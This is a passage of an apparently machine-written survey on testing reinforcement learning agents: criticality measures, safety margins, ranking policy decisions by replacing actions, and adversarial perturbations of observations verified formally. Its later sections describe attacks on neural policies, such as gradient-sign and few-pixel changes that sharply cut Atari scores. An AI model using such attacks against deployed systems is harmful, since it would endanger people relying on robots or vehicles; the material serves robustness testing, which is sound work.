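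### When the policy itself is wrong

True criticality compares random actions with the agent's own, so it can mislead if the agent is already making a mistake. If the robot had learned to turn on Bridge, its return from there would be −10. A single random action would raise the expected return to 0, which gives a true criticality of −10. Since random actions would only help, the safety margin would be unlimited, even though the robot was about to fall off.

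A Beamrider agent that steers into its own destruction is in much the same position. Grushin and colleagues expected the proxy to stay high even so, because a network's preferences reflect many similar situations, in most of which its choice was right. They checked the margins shortly before the ship's destruction in 100 episodes:

| Agent and tolerance | 1 step before | 2 steps before | 4 steps before | Average over all steps |
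|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X, 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| A3C, 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 3.09 |
| APE-X, 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 4.72 |
| A3C, 1.0 | 2.48 | 4.00 | 3.42 | 9.20 |

The A3C agent's margins were well below average four steps before the end. For APE-X, they were still about average at that point and dropped only in the last two steps.

In 47 per cent of the A3C agent's losses, the proxy one step before destruction was among the highest 5 per cent of all values. Because safety margins shrink as the proxy rises, Grushin and colleagues describe this as 47 per cent of losses falling within the lowest 5 per cent of safety margins. For APE-X the figure was 22 per cent. Both figures are far above the 5 per cent expected by chance, but even with the better proxy, more than half of the losses fell outside this range.

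A person who supervised only 5 per cent of the A3C agent's decisions might be able to prevent roughly half of its errors. But nobody intervened in the experiment, and one step may not be enough time to save the ship.

Comparing random actions with the best possible policy, instead of the agent's own policy, would eliminate the problem. Grushin and colleagues rejected this approach because the tester would first have to find the best policy, which may be harder than training the agent.

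### Do random actions resemble real mistakes?

A tester could also replace the agent's choice with the action the agent rates worst. Grushin, Woods and colleagues avoided this in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) because the agent's ratings may not reflect its policy's failings. The action rated worst may be harmless, and the test would then miss a critical state. Random actions do not depend on the agent's ratings.

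They also considered the variance of the return under random actions, which is close to the measure that Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues used. Suppose a state has 21 actions, of which the policy's choice earns 100 and all the others earn −100. A random action earns about 190 less than the policy's choice on average, and the variance is 1,814. If the actions instead earn −100, −90, −80 and so on up to 100, a random action earns only 100 less on average, but the variance is 3,667. Variance would therefore rank the second state as more critical, even though a random action loses less there.

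Random actions are a reasonable model of a controller that has failed completely, but most real errors are smaller. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists control errors, differences between simulation and reality, outside disturbances and deliberate attacks as causes of slight deviations from the intended action. A robot arm with a worn joint might miss its target by a few millimetres, whereas a uniform random command could send it anywhere within reach. The worn joint may also push the arm the same way at every step, while independent random errors partly cancel out.

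Nie and colleagues model such errors as a bounded change δ to the agent's action, with no component larger than ε. An adversary chooses δ at every step to make the agent's return as low as possible. Finding the best adversary is a reinforcement learning problem in which the agent's fixed policy is part of the environment and the adversary is rewarded for reducing the agent's reward.

Results for one kind of error may not hold for another. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments on teams of agents and separately tested random actions, greedy worst-case actions and actions from a trained adversary. They found that a team that copes with noise in every agent's actions may still fail when one agent receives noisy observations. Likewise, a safety margin based on random actions is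 not evidence of safety against other kinds of error.

Li and colleagues also distinguish robustness, meaning performance during a disturbance, from resilience, meaning recovery afterwards. True criticality combines the two, because the policy resumes control after n steps and its later losses count. The confused Pong agent's loss of a second point was a failure of resilience.

### The worst small error

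Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, define criticality by the worst error within a small limit. They study imitation learning, in which a policy learns by copying an expert's demonstrations instead of collecting reward. Such a policy nearly always deviates slightly from the expert, and they wanted to know where those deviations would ruin the task. Their measure is called SCRIM:

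C(s) = max Q̄(s, a_E + δ) − Q̄(s, a_E), over all δ with |δⱼ| ≤ εⱼ

Here a_E is the expert's action in state s, δ is the error, and εⱼ limits the error in each component of the action, such as one direction of movement. Q̄ is a network's estimate of how likely the task is to fail. The adversary receives a reward of −1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it does not, so a higher Q̄ means failure is more likely. C(s) is near zero if no permitted error makes much difference, and large if one turns a likely success into a likely failure.

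Trying every possible error would take too long, so the method freezes the imitation policy and trains an adversary to add errors to the policy's actions. It trains Q̄ at the same time. To score a demonstration, it adds the adversary's error to the expert's action in each state and measures how much Q̄ rises.

Q̄ is also calculated as if the adversary will keep interfering afterwards, which can change the ranking. In the bridge example, a single worst action reduces the robot's return by 1 point at Floor, 20 on Bridge and 10 at Junction, and these losses equal the action-value gaps. If an adversary can also force a wrong action at every later step, a robot that crosses Bridge safely will earn 0 at Junction instead of 10. Falling off Bridge then reduces its return by only 10 points, so Bridge and Junction become equally critical.

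Ciftci and colleagues tested SCRIM on four simulated robot-arm tasks: stacking cubes, turning a tap, inserting a peg and hammering a nail. Actions ranged from −1 to 1, and the error limit was 0.2 for hammering and between 0.002 and 0.005 for the other tasks. In a hammering demonstration, the score was highest just before the gripper closed on the handle, when a small misalignment can make the hammer slip out later.

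To check whether the scores predict damage, they disturbed the policy at 5 per cent of its steps for cubes and taps, 10 per cent for hammering and 30 per cent for pegs. The table gives the drop in success rate, in percentage points, over 100 episodes per condition.

| Disturbance | Cubes | Tap | Peg | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary, at high-scoring steps | 13 | 13 | 13 | 20 |
| Adversary, at randomly chosen steps | 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
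| Random error of the same maximum size, at high-scoring steps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A success rate measured over 100 episodes can be off by several points, so the gap between 13 and 6 would not be convincing alone. But in all four tasks, the adversary did at least twice as much damage at high-scoring steps as at random ones, while small random errors at the high-scoring steps did almost none.

An occasional small random error rarely pushes the agent in a damaging direction, but such errors at every step can ruin a delicate task. When Ciftci and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.005 at every step of the cube task, the success rate fell from 72 to 24 per cent.

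The adversary may exaggerate the danger, because an imitation policy's errors are not chosen to cause failure. Retraining gives better evidence that the scores matter for ordinary errors. Ciftci and colleagues trained new policies with high-scoring states sampled more often. Average success over the four tasks rose from 48.5 to 61.5 per cent, including increases from 68 to 91 per cent on the cube task and from 61 to 83 per cent on hammering. Peg insertion did not improve. In the cube task, the original policy had made its larger errors in the more critical states, so the added training there had larger errors to reduce. In peg insertion, the original policy was already fairly accurate in those states.

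They also trained the adversary on a real robot arm, which took 50 attempts at stacking cubes and 150 at hanging a roll of tape on a hook. Retraining with the resulting scores raised successes out of 25 from 14 to 19 on cubes and from 14 to 22 on tape, though the gain on cubes could be due to chance.

A theorem in the same paper supports weighting states in this way. It bounds how far the policy's performance J(π) can fall below the expert's:

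J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ average of [C(s) × ‖π(s) − a_E‖²] / ((1 − γ)ε²) + smaller terms

The average is over the states the expert visits, and the double bars measure the size of the policy's error. The same error therefore counts more in a critical state. The theorem assumes that value changes smoothly with the action, which is doubtful where a gripper either catches an object or drops it. It also assumes exact scores. Ciftci and colleagues say the theorem motivates their method but does not guarantee the result.

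### Where the two definitions disagree

Suppose a robot chooses a steering angle between −90 and 90 degrees, its policy always steers straight ahead, and it loses 20 points if it falls. On a wide bridge, it falls only if it steers more than 30 degrees off course. A uniform random angle makes it fall two times out of three, for an expected loss of 13.3 points, but an error of up to 5 degrees never does. Elsewhere, it falls into a hole only if it steers between 3 and 6 degrees to the left. A random angle makes it fall one time in 60, for an expected loss of 0.33 points, but an adversary that can change the angle by up to 5 degrees can make it fall every time. Which state is more critical therefore depends on whether criticality is measured by the expected loss from a random action or by the worst loss from a small error.

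The scores also depend on the limit. If the adversary could shift the angle by 35 degrees, both places would score 20. Ciftci and colleagues set the limit by adding random errors of increasing size to the policy and checking how success changes. The limit is too small if success does not change, and too large if success collapses, because every state then looks critical.

One of their comparisons nearly tests the two definitions against each other. They also retrained policies using the highest action value minus the average as the weight, which estimates the loss from one random action. Average success was 46 per cent, slightly worse than with no weighting. This is weak evidence against defining critical states by random actions, because the action values came from a network trained only on the original policy's behaviour, which included few wild actions, so its estimates for such actions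 may have been inaccurate. They did not simulate the random actions, whereas Grushin and colleagues do.

SCRIM can also be wrong if its adversary is poorly trained. When Ciftci and colleagues used an adversary and Q̄ from halfway through training, in three of the four tasks disturbing the high-scoring steps did no more damage than disturbing random steps had done. Full training took between 100,000 and a million simulated steps, depending on the task. A tester who uses random actions doesn't need to train an adversary, and so won't miss a critical state because the adversary was weak.

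The worst-case definition has an advantage when the policy itself is wrong. If a robot has learned to turn in the Bridge state, true criticality there is negative. SCRIM instead measures the effect of deviating from the expert's action, which is keep, so Bridge still counts as critical if the error limit allows a deviation large enough to send the robot over the edge. This only works in states the expert visited. If the policy reaches a state outside the demonstrations, they provide no score for it.

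## Ranking decisions by replacing them

Grushin and colleagues measure criticality at one chosen moment by replacing the next n actions with random ones. A tester can instead alter decisions throughout an episode, repeat this over thousands of episodes, and work out which alterations tended to accompany failure. This scores every state the episodes visited. The method requires only a simulator that can run whole episodes. The simulator does not have to be able to return to a saved state, and the tester does not need a formal model to calculate the ranking from.

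### A method from software debugging

To find bugs with spectrum-based fault localisation, programmers run a program on many tests, record which statements each test executes, and look for those executed more often in failed tests than in successful ones. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2021) applied this to trained policies by recording the states in which an agent took a default action instead of its own.

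The tester chooses the default, such as "repeat the previous action" or "take a random action", and a pass mark, such as a minimum return. The procedure is then:

1. Start an episode. Whenever the agent reaches a new state, decide at random whether it will use the default there. The probability of this is the mutation rate, μ.
2. Stick to that decision if the agent returns to the state in the same episode.
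3. Record whether the episode passed or failed.
4. After many episodes, count how often the default and the policy's own action led to a pass or a failure in each state, using only the episodes that visited it.

If μ is too high, almost every episode fails, and if it is too low, there are too few alterations to learn from. Pouget and colleagues set it to 0.2 in most of their experiments. They also needed the same states to recur across episodes, so in large environments they treated similar states as one. For Atari games, they did this by shrinking each image to 18 by 14 pixels.

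They scored the states with four formulas from software testing. One of them, called Tarantula, can be written as:

score(s) = (D_fail / N_fail) / (D_fail / N_fail + D_pass / N_pass)

N_fail and N_pass are the numbers of failed and passed episodes that visited state s, and D_fail and D_pass are the numbers of those that used the default there. A score of 0.5 means that the default was equally common in failures and passes, and a score of 1 means that it occurred only in failures. (The paper's version counts the policy's own actions instead of the defaults. Taken literally, that would put the most important states last.)

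Suppose the default for the bridge robot is turn, μ is 0.2, and an episode passes if its return is at least 9. If 1,000 episodes match the expected frequencies exactly, the counts are:

| State | Default, failed | Default, passed | Own action, failed | Own action, passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 72 | 128 | 288 | 512 | 0.5 |
| Bridge | 200 | 0 | 160 | 640 | 1 |
| Junction | 160 | 0 | 0 | 640 | 1 |

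Bridge and Junction tie, even though a wrong action loses twice as many points on Bridge, because the pass mark only separates failed episodes from passed ones and ignores how many points were lost. Ochiai, another of the four formulas, ranks Junction higher, with a score of 1 against 0.75 for Bridge. Some episodes crossed Bridge correctly but failed later at Junction, which weakens the link between failure and using the default on Bridge. With a pass mark of 10, even losing one point at Floor counts as a failure, and Tarantula gives all three states a score of 1.

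### The ranking depends on the default

If the default is turn, the robot loses 1 point when one decision is replaced at Floor, 20 on Bridge and 10 at Junction. If the default is keep, the replacement changes nothing and every state scores zero. "Repeat the previous action" also changes nothing on Bridge and at Junction, because the robot's previous action was always keep.

A score of zero means that the policy does no better than the default in that state, though the state may still be dangerous. This comparison with the default can be what the tester needs. Pouget and colleagues give the example of testing a car for crashes with "continue driving forwards" as the default. The ranking then shows which of the policy's decisions affect crashes, compared with that default.

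The choice of default can also produce misleading patterns in the scores. In MiniGrid, a set of simple grid mazes, Pouget and colleagues found that squares where the agent turned scored as more important than squares where it walked straight. Their default was to repeat the previous action, which the policy does anyway on a straight stretch, so the replacement changes nothing there.

### Testing the ranking by pruning the policy

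Pouget and colleagues had no correct ranking to compare theirs with, so they tested it indirectly by building pruned policies, which follow the original policy in the highest-ranked states and use the default everywhere else. If the ranking is good, a pruned policy should perform well with only a few of the original decisions. The table shows the percentage of original decisions needed to recover 90 per cent of the original performance, with "repeat the previous action" as the default. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The last three rows are Atari games.

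| Environment | States kept, by rank | States kept, random order | Steps using the policy, by rank | Steps using the policy, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31 | 65 | 22 | 69 |
| MiniGrid | 49 | 99 | 76 | 98 |
| Pong | 21 | 79 | 42 | 78 |
| Breakout | 10 | 100 | 54 | 99 |
| StarGunner | 40 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

The two measures can differ widely. In StarGunner, the pruned policy used the default in 60 per cent of the states, but it visited those states so rarely that it followed the original policy in 99 per cent of its steps. The results for CartPole and Pong are stronger evidence, because the agent took the default action most of the time in those games.

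In 6 of the 23 Atari games, no pruned policy recovered 90 per cent of the original performance, even with the original action restored in every ranked state. The agent kept reaching states that the ranking runs had never visited, where it took the default action. In Boxing, these made up 75 per cent of the states it visited. The figures are also somewhat biased in the ranking's favour, because Pouget and colleagues took the best result from the four formulas at each point.

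In an appendix, the full version of *Ranking Policy Decisions* repeats the experiments with random actions as the default. It concludes that the choice did not affect its findings, and the difference was small in most games. But the share of steps that had to follow the policy rose from 42 to 96 per cent in Pong and from 22 to 61 per cent in CartPole, and three more Atari games failed to reach the 90 per cent level.

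They also compared a good CartPole policy with a weaker one whose training they had stopped early. The two chose the same action in 80 per cent of the top-ranked tenth of states, but in only about 64 per cent of all states. A tester who checked only the top-ranked states could therefore miss much of what made the weaker policy worse.

### Measuring the effect on return

*Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) replaced the fault-localisation formulas with the average loss of return when one random action replaces the policy's choice. This is in effect true criticality for a single random action, so the bridge robot's states again score 0.5, 10 and 5. Unlike Tarantula, this measure distinguishes Bridge from Junction because it uses the size of the loss.

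McNamee and Chockler tested the causal measure on 20 MiniGrid environments in which the agent had to avoid lava. Policies pruned using it performed about as well overall as those pruned using fault localisation, but McNamee and Chockler argued that the causal measure is more direct and easier to interpret.

Scores for single states can miss decisions that matter only in combination. Suppose a robot has two chances to brake before a wall, either of which is enough. Replacing either decision alone does no harm, so the causal measure gives both a score of zero. The fault-localisation method sometimes replaces both, but with μ at 0.2 this happens in only 4 per cent of episodes. In *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, Levin and Chockler (2023) used statistical covariance to group states into clusters and ranked the clusters. They argue that this describes the importance of states more accurately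 than ranking them individually.

### EDGE: predicting the result from recorded episodes

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) can be used when a tester has only recordings of an agent, because it does not need the policy's network or its action values. It trains a model to predict an episode's final reward from the episode's states and actions, then uses the model to estimate which steps mattered.

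A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, turns each step into a list of numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs have correlated outputs, then converts these lists into one value per step, taking into account similarities between steps and between whole episodes. The model uses a weighted sum of these values to predict the reward, and steps with large weights count as important.

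The basic version uses the same weight for a given step in all episodes, so a large weight on step 30 marks that step as important in every episode. To explain a particular episode, Guo and colleagues also look for steps that are strongly correlated with the important ones.

The model can learn only from differences in the final reward. The bridge robot always earns 10, so its recordings give the model no differences to learn from. The model may also pick out the step at which the result becomes obvious instead of the decision that caused it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. Guo and colleagues attribute the loss to the agent being out of position, which suggests that an earlier move may have caused it.

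The EDGE paper tested explanations by replacing the actions they marked as important. It replayed an episode up to the longest unbroken run of important steps, replaced the actions in that run with random ones, and let the policy finish the game. An explanation scored well if a short run of replacements caused a large change in the final reward. EDGE did better than the other explanation methods in all three games tested.

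EDGE also used 2,000 winning episodes per game to choose 30 steps that were often important. Forcing random actions at those steps in new games lowered the agent's win rate in Pong by 65 percentage points, compared with 30 points for the next-best method. In the other two games, which involved simulated humanoids, EDGE led by only one or two points, which could be due to chance.

### StateMask: learning which decisions can be blanked out

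Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, trained a second network, the mask, to decide at each step whether to let the policy act or to replace its choice with a random different action. The policy itself stays fixed. The mask learns by reinforcement learning to solve this problem:

minimise |J(with mask) − J(without mask)|, while replacing at least a share c of the actions

J is the expected return. The condition on c stops the mask from leaving every action unchanged. After training, a state counts as important if the mask is likely to leave the policy's action unchanged.

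If the mask could blank only one of the bridge robot's decisions, the best choice would be Floor, which loses 1 point. If it had to blank two, the best would be Floor and Junction, which loses 11 points and leaves the robot in control on Bridge. The mask learns which decisions it can blank together, whereas McNamee and Chockler's measure scores them one by one.

The method requires a simulator and the ability to query the policy for its action in any state, but not access to the policy's weights or action values. Cheng and colleagues tested it on ten games. The masked agents' average returns differed from the originals' by 5.17 per cent on average and by 14.98 per cent in the worst case, so the mask did not always preserve the return closely.

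The StateMask paper compares its method with others by forcing random actions at the 10 per cent of steps that each method rated most important. One of the other methods, like Huang and colleagues' measure, subtracts the average action value from the highest. The table shows how many percentage points the agent's win rate fell. You-Shall-Not-Pass is a contest between a runner and a blocker, and DouDizhu is a card game.

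| Game | StateMask | EDGE | Highest minus average action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 84.9 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 35.9 | 2.6 | 28.9 |
| Connect 4 | 35.4 | 33.3 | 22.6 |
| DouDizhu | 29.9 | 0.3 | 25.2 |
| StarCraft II | 83.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 |

StateMask did the most damage in every game, though its small lead over EDGE in Connect 4 may be due to chance. The test favors StateMask because its mask was trained on the effects of random actions, which the attack also uses. The results also depend on the details of the attack. Guo and colleagues' own attack with EDGE lowered the win rate in You-Shall-Not-Pass by 35 points, compared with 2.6 points in this test.

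Cheng and colleagues also showed 41 people videos of a game with the critical steps highlighted by four different methods. Of these people, 71 per cent said StateMask's choices best matched their intuition when the agent was nearly optimal, and 59 per cent said so when it was weaker. The study measures whether an explanation seems plausible, and people's intuitions about an agent can be wrong.

StateMask can miss important decisions when a policy makes mistakes. Suppose replacing a bad decision would gain 10 points and replacing a good one would lose 10. The mask can replace both without changing the return, so both decisions look unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it for future work.

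*RICE* (2024) builds on StateMask and simplifies the mask's training by giving the mask a bonus each time it replaces an action, so a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train it. *RICE* then trains the agent further, using the most important states as extra starting points.

*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) extends the approach to teams of agents. Each agent has its own mask, and the agents share lists of the states in which they have already tried random actions, so that they can focus on other states. Maliha and Hougen report more faithful explanations and faster learning than with earlier methods, in tests that included motorway driving and simulated football. However, their algorithm trains the policies and masks together, so it does not directly explain an already trained policy.

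### Comparing the chosen states with random ones

Replacing actions in a method's highest-ranked states will often lower the return even if the ranking is worthless, because replacing enough actions anywhere does harm. A simple control is to replace the same number of actions in randomly chosen states. If the bridge robot's default action is turn, replacing its decision on Bridge lowers the return by 20 points, while replacing one decision at random lowers it by about 10.3 on average. Ciftci and colleagues used this kind of control when they attacked high-scoring steps and random steps equally often.

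Salla and Stepputtis (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, show why a control may need to match more than the number of interventions. They built an agent that can process an observation up to eight times before acting and learns when to stop. To test whether the decisions with the most processing needed it, they forced the agent to stop after one round at roughly the top quarter of decisions, ranked by amount of processing. In the control, they did the same at an equal number of randomly chosen decisions.

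Across nine tasks, intervening on the targeted decisions reduced the reward by 0.089 on average, and intervening on random ones reduced it by 0.043. But the targeted decisions used more rounds of processing, so intervening on them removed more. In one task, where a robot arm picks up a cube, each targeted intervention removed 4.8 rounds on average and each random one removed 2.5. When Salla and Stepputtis matched the total number of rounds removed, the average difference in reward shrank from 0.046 to 0.012. The difference remained clear in seven of the eleven tasks where the interventions had any effect, and almost disappeared in the other four.

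The same problem arises when a tester replaces actions. If the default action often matches the policy's choice in the random control states, many replacements there change nothing, and the ranking looks better than it is. With continuous actions such as steering angles, the size of the change also needs to be similar in both groups of states.

Salla and Stepputtis also compared the decisions that received the most processing with events that the simulator could label as critical, such as the moment a gripper closes. In the cube task, 49 per cent of these decisions were close to a critical event, and they included 74 per cent of the critical decisions. When the researchers counted the entire grasping, lifting and holding phases as critical, the figures changed to 81 and 65 per cent. The result therefore depends on how the tester defines a critical state.

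They also warn that an altered policy can visit different states after its first altered action, so the measured difference includes the effects of ending up somewhere else. For example, a tester might plan to make the bridge robot turn at both Bridge and Junction and expect a loss of 20 + 10 = 30 points. The actual loss is 20, because the robot falls off the bridge and never reaches Junction. The tester has also made only one replacement, so a control with two would not be a fair match.

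To avoid this, a tester can replace single decisions from saved states, as in the measurement of true criticality. Every comparison then starts from a state that the original policy visits. But this method cannot detect decisions that matter only in combination, and it leaves out unfamiliar states. Altering whole episodes does reach such states, which Pouget and colleagues regard as an advantage because they can then rank decisions in parts of the environment that the policy rarely visits.

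## Small changes in the observation that change the action

Replacing an agent's action shows how much a wrong decision would reduce the return. A sensor error changes the decision only if it is large enough to make another action rank above the preferred one, and the required size varies greatly from state to state.

### The minimal perturbation

The minimal perturbation of a state is the smallest change of observation that makes the policy choose a different action there. If o is the observation and δ the change, its size is:

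d(o) = smallest ‖δ‖ for which the policy's action at o + δ differs from its action at o

The double bars stand for a measure of size. One common choice is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Another is the maximum norm, the largest change to any single input number.

A tester with access to the network can estimate this distance. Let g(o) be the preference gap, the logit of the preferred action minus the logit of an alternative. The policy switches once g falls below zero. For a small change, g behaves almost like a straight line:

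g(o + δ) ≈ g(o) + ∇g(o) · δ

The gradient ∇g lists how fast g changes with each input number. A change of a given length lowers g most if it points directly against the gradient, and each unit of length then lowers g by ‖∇g‖. The gap therefore closes after a distance of about

d(o) ≈ g(o) / ‖∇g(o)‖

With more than two actions, the tester repeats this for each alternative and takes the shortest distance. If the error budget limits the change to each input separately, the divisor is instead the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because every input can move by the full amount in whichever direction lowers g.

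In the bridge example, a sensor error lowers the preference for keep by the size of the error. The gradient therefore has size 1, and the distances equal the logit differences, which are 0.1 at Floor, 3 on Bridge and 0.2 at Junction. An error of 0.25 could make the robot turn at Floor or Junction but not on Bridge, so the action is hardest to change in the most critical state. A steeper gradient could make it the easiest to change there. If each unit of error lowered the logit difference on Bridge by 60, an error just above 0.05 would send the robot over the edge, although its logits in normal operation would be unchanged.

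The formula also explains why tiny changes to an image can so easily change a policy's action. An agent that plays Atari video games typically receives the last four screens, each 84 by 84 pixels, as 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the preference gap is 1 and each number changes it at a rate of 0.01. Turning one pixel from black to white then moves the gap by only 0.01. But shifting every pixel by 0.0036, in whichever direction narrows the gap, closes it. That shift is smaller than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

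### Gradient steps

The simplest attack takes one step along the gradient. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied a method from image classification, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), to trained agents:

new observation = o + ε × sign(∇J)

J is the negative logarithm of the probability of the preferred action, so raising J makes that action less likely. The attack moves every pixel by the full budget ε, up or down depending on which direction raises J. It needs only one gradient calculation per step, but it fixes the size of the change in advance, so it does not find the smallest change that would alter the action.

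"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" trained agents on four Atari games with three algorithms, DQN, TRPO and A3C, and perturbed every observation. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 cut the agent's score by half or more. That limit is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so rounding to 8-bit values would remove the change. The result shows how sensitive the networks were, but an attacker could use changes this small only by altering the numbers after that rounding.

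A variant of the attack changed a few pixels by large amounts instead of changing every pixel slightly. For the same total change, it lowered scores the most. In one Pong example, it added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball.

Huang, Papernot and colleagues also attacked policies without using the target policy's network, by computing the perturbations from separate policies trained on the same game. These perturbations worked less well, particularly when the two policies were trained with different algorithms, but they still lowered the score significantly in most games.

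### Optimising for the smallest change

To find the minimal perturbation itself, a tester needs a search that keeps shrinking the change. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes two standard methods, both from image classification. DeepFool applies the straight-line estimate above, moves the observation to the estimated switching point, computes a new gradient there and repeats until the action changes. The Carlini–Wagner method minimises a sum of two terms:

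c × J(o + δ) + ‖δ‖²

In this formula, J is low when the policy picks a different action, so the first term favours changing the action and the second favours a small change to the observation. The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. An elastic-net version adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes, which concentrates the perturbation on fewer pixels.

### Search using outputs only

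A tester without the weights can still propose changes and watch how the action probabilities respond. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, did this with a genetic algorithm. It starts with ten candidate changes, each consisting of pixel positions and new brightness values, keeps the best, and combines and randomly alters them to make the next ten. The score of a candidate is

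highest probability of any other action − probability of the original action

The search stops when the score turns positive, which means the action has changed, or after 400 queries. This is far fewer queries than estimating one gradient by nudging each pixel would take, partly because the search alters only a handful of pixels.

Qu and colleagues attacked agents from four training algorithms on six Atari games, choosing moments when the policy strongly preferred one action. In Breakout, changing one pixel per attacked screen cut all four agents' scores by more than half. One agent's average score fell from 224 to 13.7 after attacks on about six screens out of 535. In Qbert, changing two pixels per attacked screen cut another agent's score from 10,000 to zero. These changes were small only in pixel count, since each altered pixel could take any brightness from black to white.

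Neighbouring screens in a game look alike, so a change that works on one often works on the next. When the researchers started each search from the previous solution, they found a working change much faster, and sometimes the previous solution worked as it was. On some screens, searches from random starting points found nothing within the limit, although a usable change existed. An attacker can also train a second network to produce the changes. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such networks, which learn by reinforcement learning and need no access to the policy's weights.

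### Proving that no small change works

Formal verification either finds an observation within the error budget that changes the policy's action or proves mathematically that none exists.

A common technique, interval propagation, replaces each input number with the range of values it could take and calculates the resulting range at every layer. If the final range for the preference gap is entirely above zero, no change within the budget can alter the action. On Bridge, an error of up to 1 in either direction leaves the gap between 2 and 4, which proves that the robot will keep the same action.

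In larger networks, the calculated ranges are too wide. Suppose a network calculates the gap as 0.2 + x − x, with x between 0 and 1 reaching the output along two separate paths. The true gap is always 0.2, but interval propagation treats the two paths as independent and gives a range from −0.8 to 1.2. Splitting the input range and checking each piece separately fixes this. With six equal pieces, the calculated gap is at least 0.03 in every piece, which proves that the gap is positive over the whole input range.

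The number of pieces can grow very quickly with the size of the network and its input. The general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

### The Adversarial Rate study

In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) used verification to measure an agent's Adversarial Rate, the percentage of its input range in which the policy breaks a stated safety rule. They first used a fast approximate counter, but it is unreliable when the rate is below about 1 per cent, so they repeated the analysis in those cases with a full verifier.

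Their simpler environment was a grid with obstacles. The agent received its position with random noise of up to half a cell, readings from four obstacle sensors and the position of its target. The rule forbade it to move towards an obstacle its sensors detected. Since every collision breaks this rule, an agent with a violation rate of zero could never collide.

In tests of 500 episodes each, about 120,000 actions per agent, 25 trained agents had no collisions, but the verifier found violations in all of them. The average violation rate for each of the five training seeds, the random starting points of training, was between 0.05 and 0.09 per cent. Agents that started close to the violations collided in 1.1 to 2.1 per cent of runs. The search covered the same range of position errors as normal operating noise, so these faults did not depend on unusually large errors.

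An Adversarial Rate is not a probability of failure. If ordinary runs had covered the unsafe range evenly, a rate of 0.05 per cent would have produced about 60 collisions in 120,000 actions, or about six if only a tenth of the actions had taken place beside an obstacle. No collisions occurred, which suggests that ordinary runs rarely produced the unsafe inputs. A change in the task or starting conditions could make them more common.

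In the second environment, simulated wheeled robots each steered using 15 distance readings. They collided in 1 to 2 per cent of ordinary runs and in 17 to 23 per cent of runs that began near violations. The faults were specific to each network. When four of the robots started near the violations of a fifth, they collided in only 1 to 3 per cent of runs.

The unsafe areas also moved during training. Between two snapshots of one grid agent taken 20 updates apart, the rate fell by more than half in a cell near the lower left and rose about fourfold in a cell at the right edge. Larger networks had higher rates. When the network grew from two layers of 32 neurons to six layers of 256, the average rose from 0.09 to 0.20 per cent in the grid and from 1.69 to 4.59 per cent for the robot. Corsi and colleagues therefore suggest that small networks may be preferable where safety matters.

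### What a failed search shows

If a search finds a change of size 0.01 that changes the action, the minimal perturbation is no larger than 0.01. Failing to find one is little evidence that no such change exists, because the search may have started in a bad place, as some of the random searches in Atari did, or stopped too early.

The gradient can also be useless. A DQN agent always picks the action with the highest estimated value, and a tiny change in the image almost never changes that choice, so the gradient of the choice is zero nearly everywhere. Huang, Papernot and colleagues avoided this by converting the values to probabilities with softmax before computing the gradient. Without that step, their attack would have failed on the DQN agents, which were more vulnerable than the others.

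If a verifier proves that no change of up to 0.005 alters the action, then 0.005 is a lower bound on the minimal perturbation, which must be larger. But methods such as interval propagation can fail to prove a property that is true, so a failed proof is not evidence of a fault.

Each proof applies to one range of observations, one limit on the size of the change and one way of measuring that size. A proof that allows each pixel to change by 1/255 doesn't cover a camera tilted by one degree, which changes some pixels much more. But if a policy has no memory and the proof holds at every step of a run, no sequence of permitted errors can alter the run, because the agent takes the same actions it would have taken without them. If even one action can change, the agent may reach states for which the tester has proved nothing.

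### Scoring fragile states

Verifying every state is slow, so testers also want a quick score that picks out the states most sensitive to small changes. Sui, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning of Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, proposed one for agents that predict a probability for each possible return rather than only the average. Their influence measure is:

FI = largest possible value of (change in expected return)² / (change in predicted distribution)²

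"Largest" means over all directions in which the observation could change, in the limit of very small changes. The expected return here is the network's own estimate. Dividing by the change in the distribution keeps the score the same if the tester expresses the inputs in different units. It can be computed from gradients:

FI = ∇fᵀ G⁻¹ ∇f

Here f is the expected return and the matrix G describes how fast the predicted distribution changes in each direction.

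FI was computed for every step of a Breakout game about 2,000 steps long. Step 1355 had a high FI. The agent's estimated values for its four actions were 6.28, 6.52, 4.12 and 6.41, and it chose the second. After a very small change to the observation along the gradient, it moved right while the ball was falling to the lower left, and its final game score was 11 per cent lower. Step 1414 had a low FI, and the same kind of change shifted none of the action values by more than 0.004.

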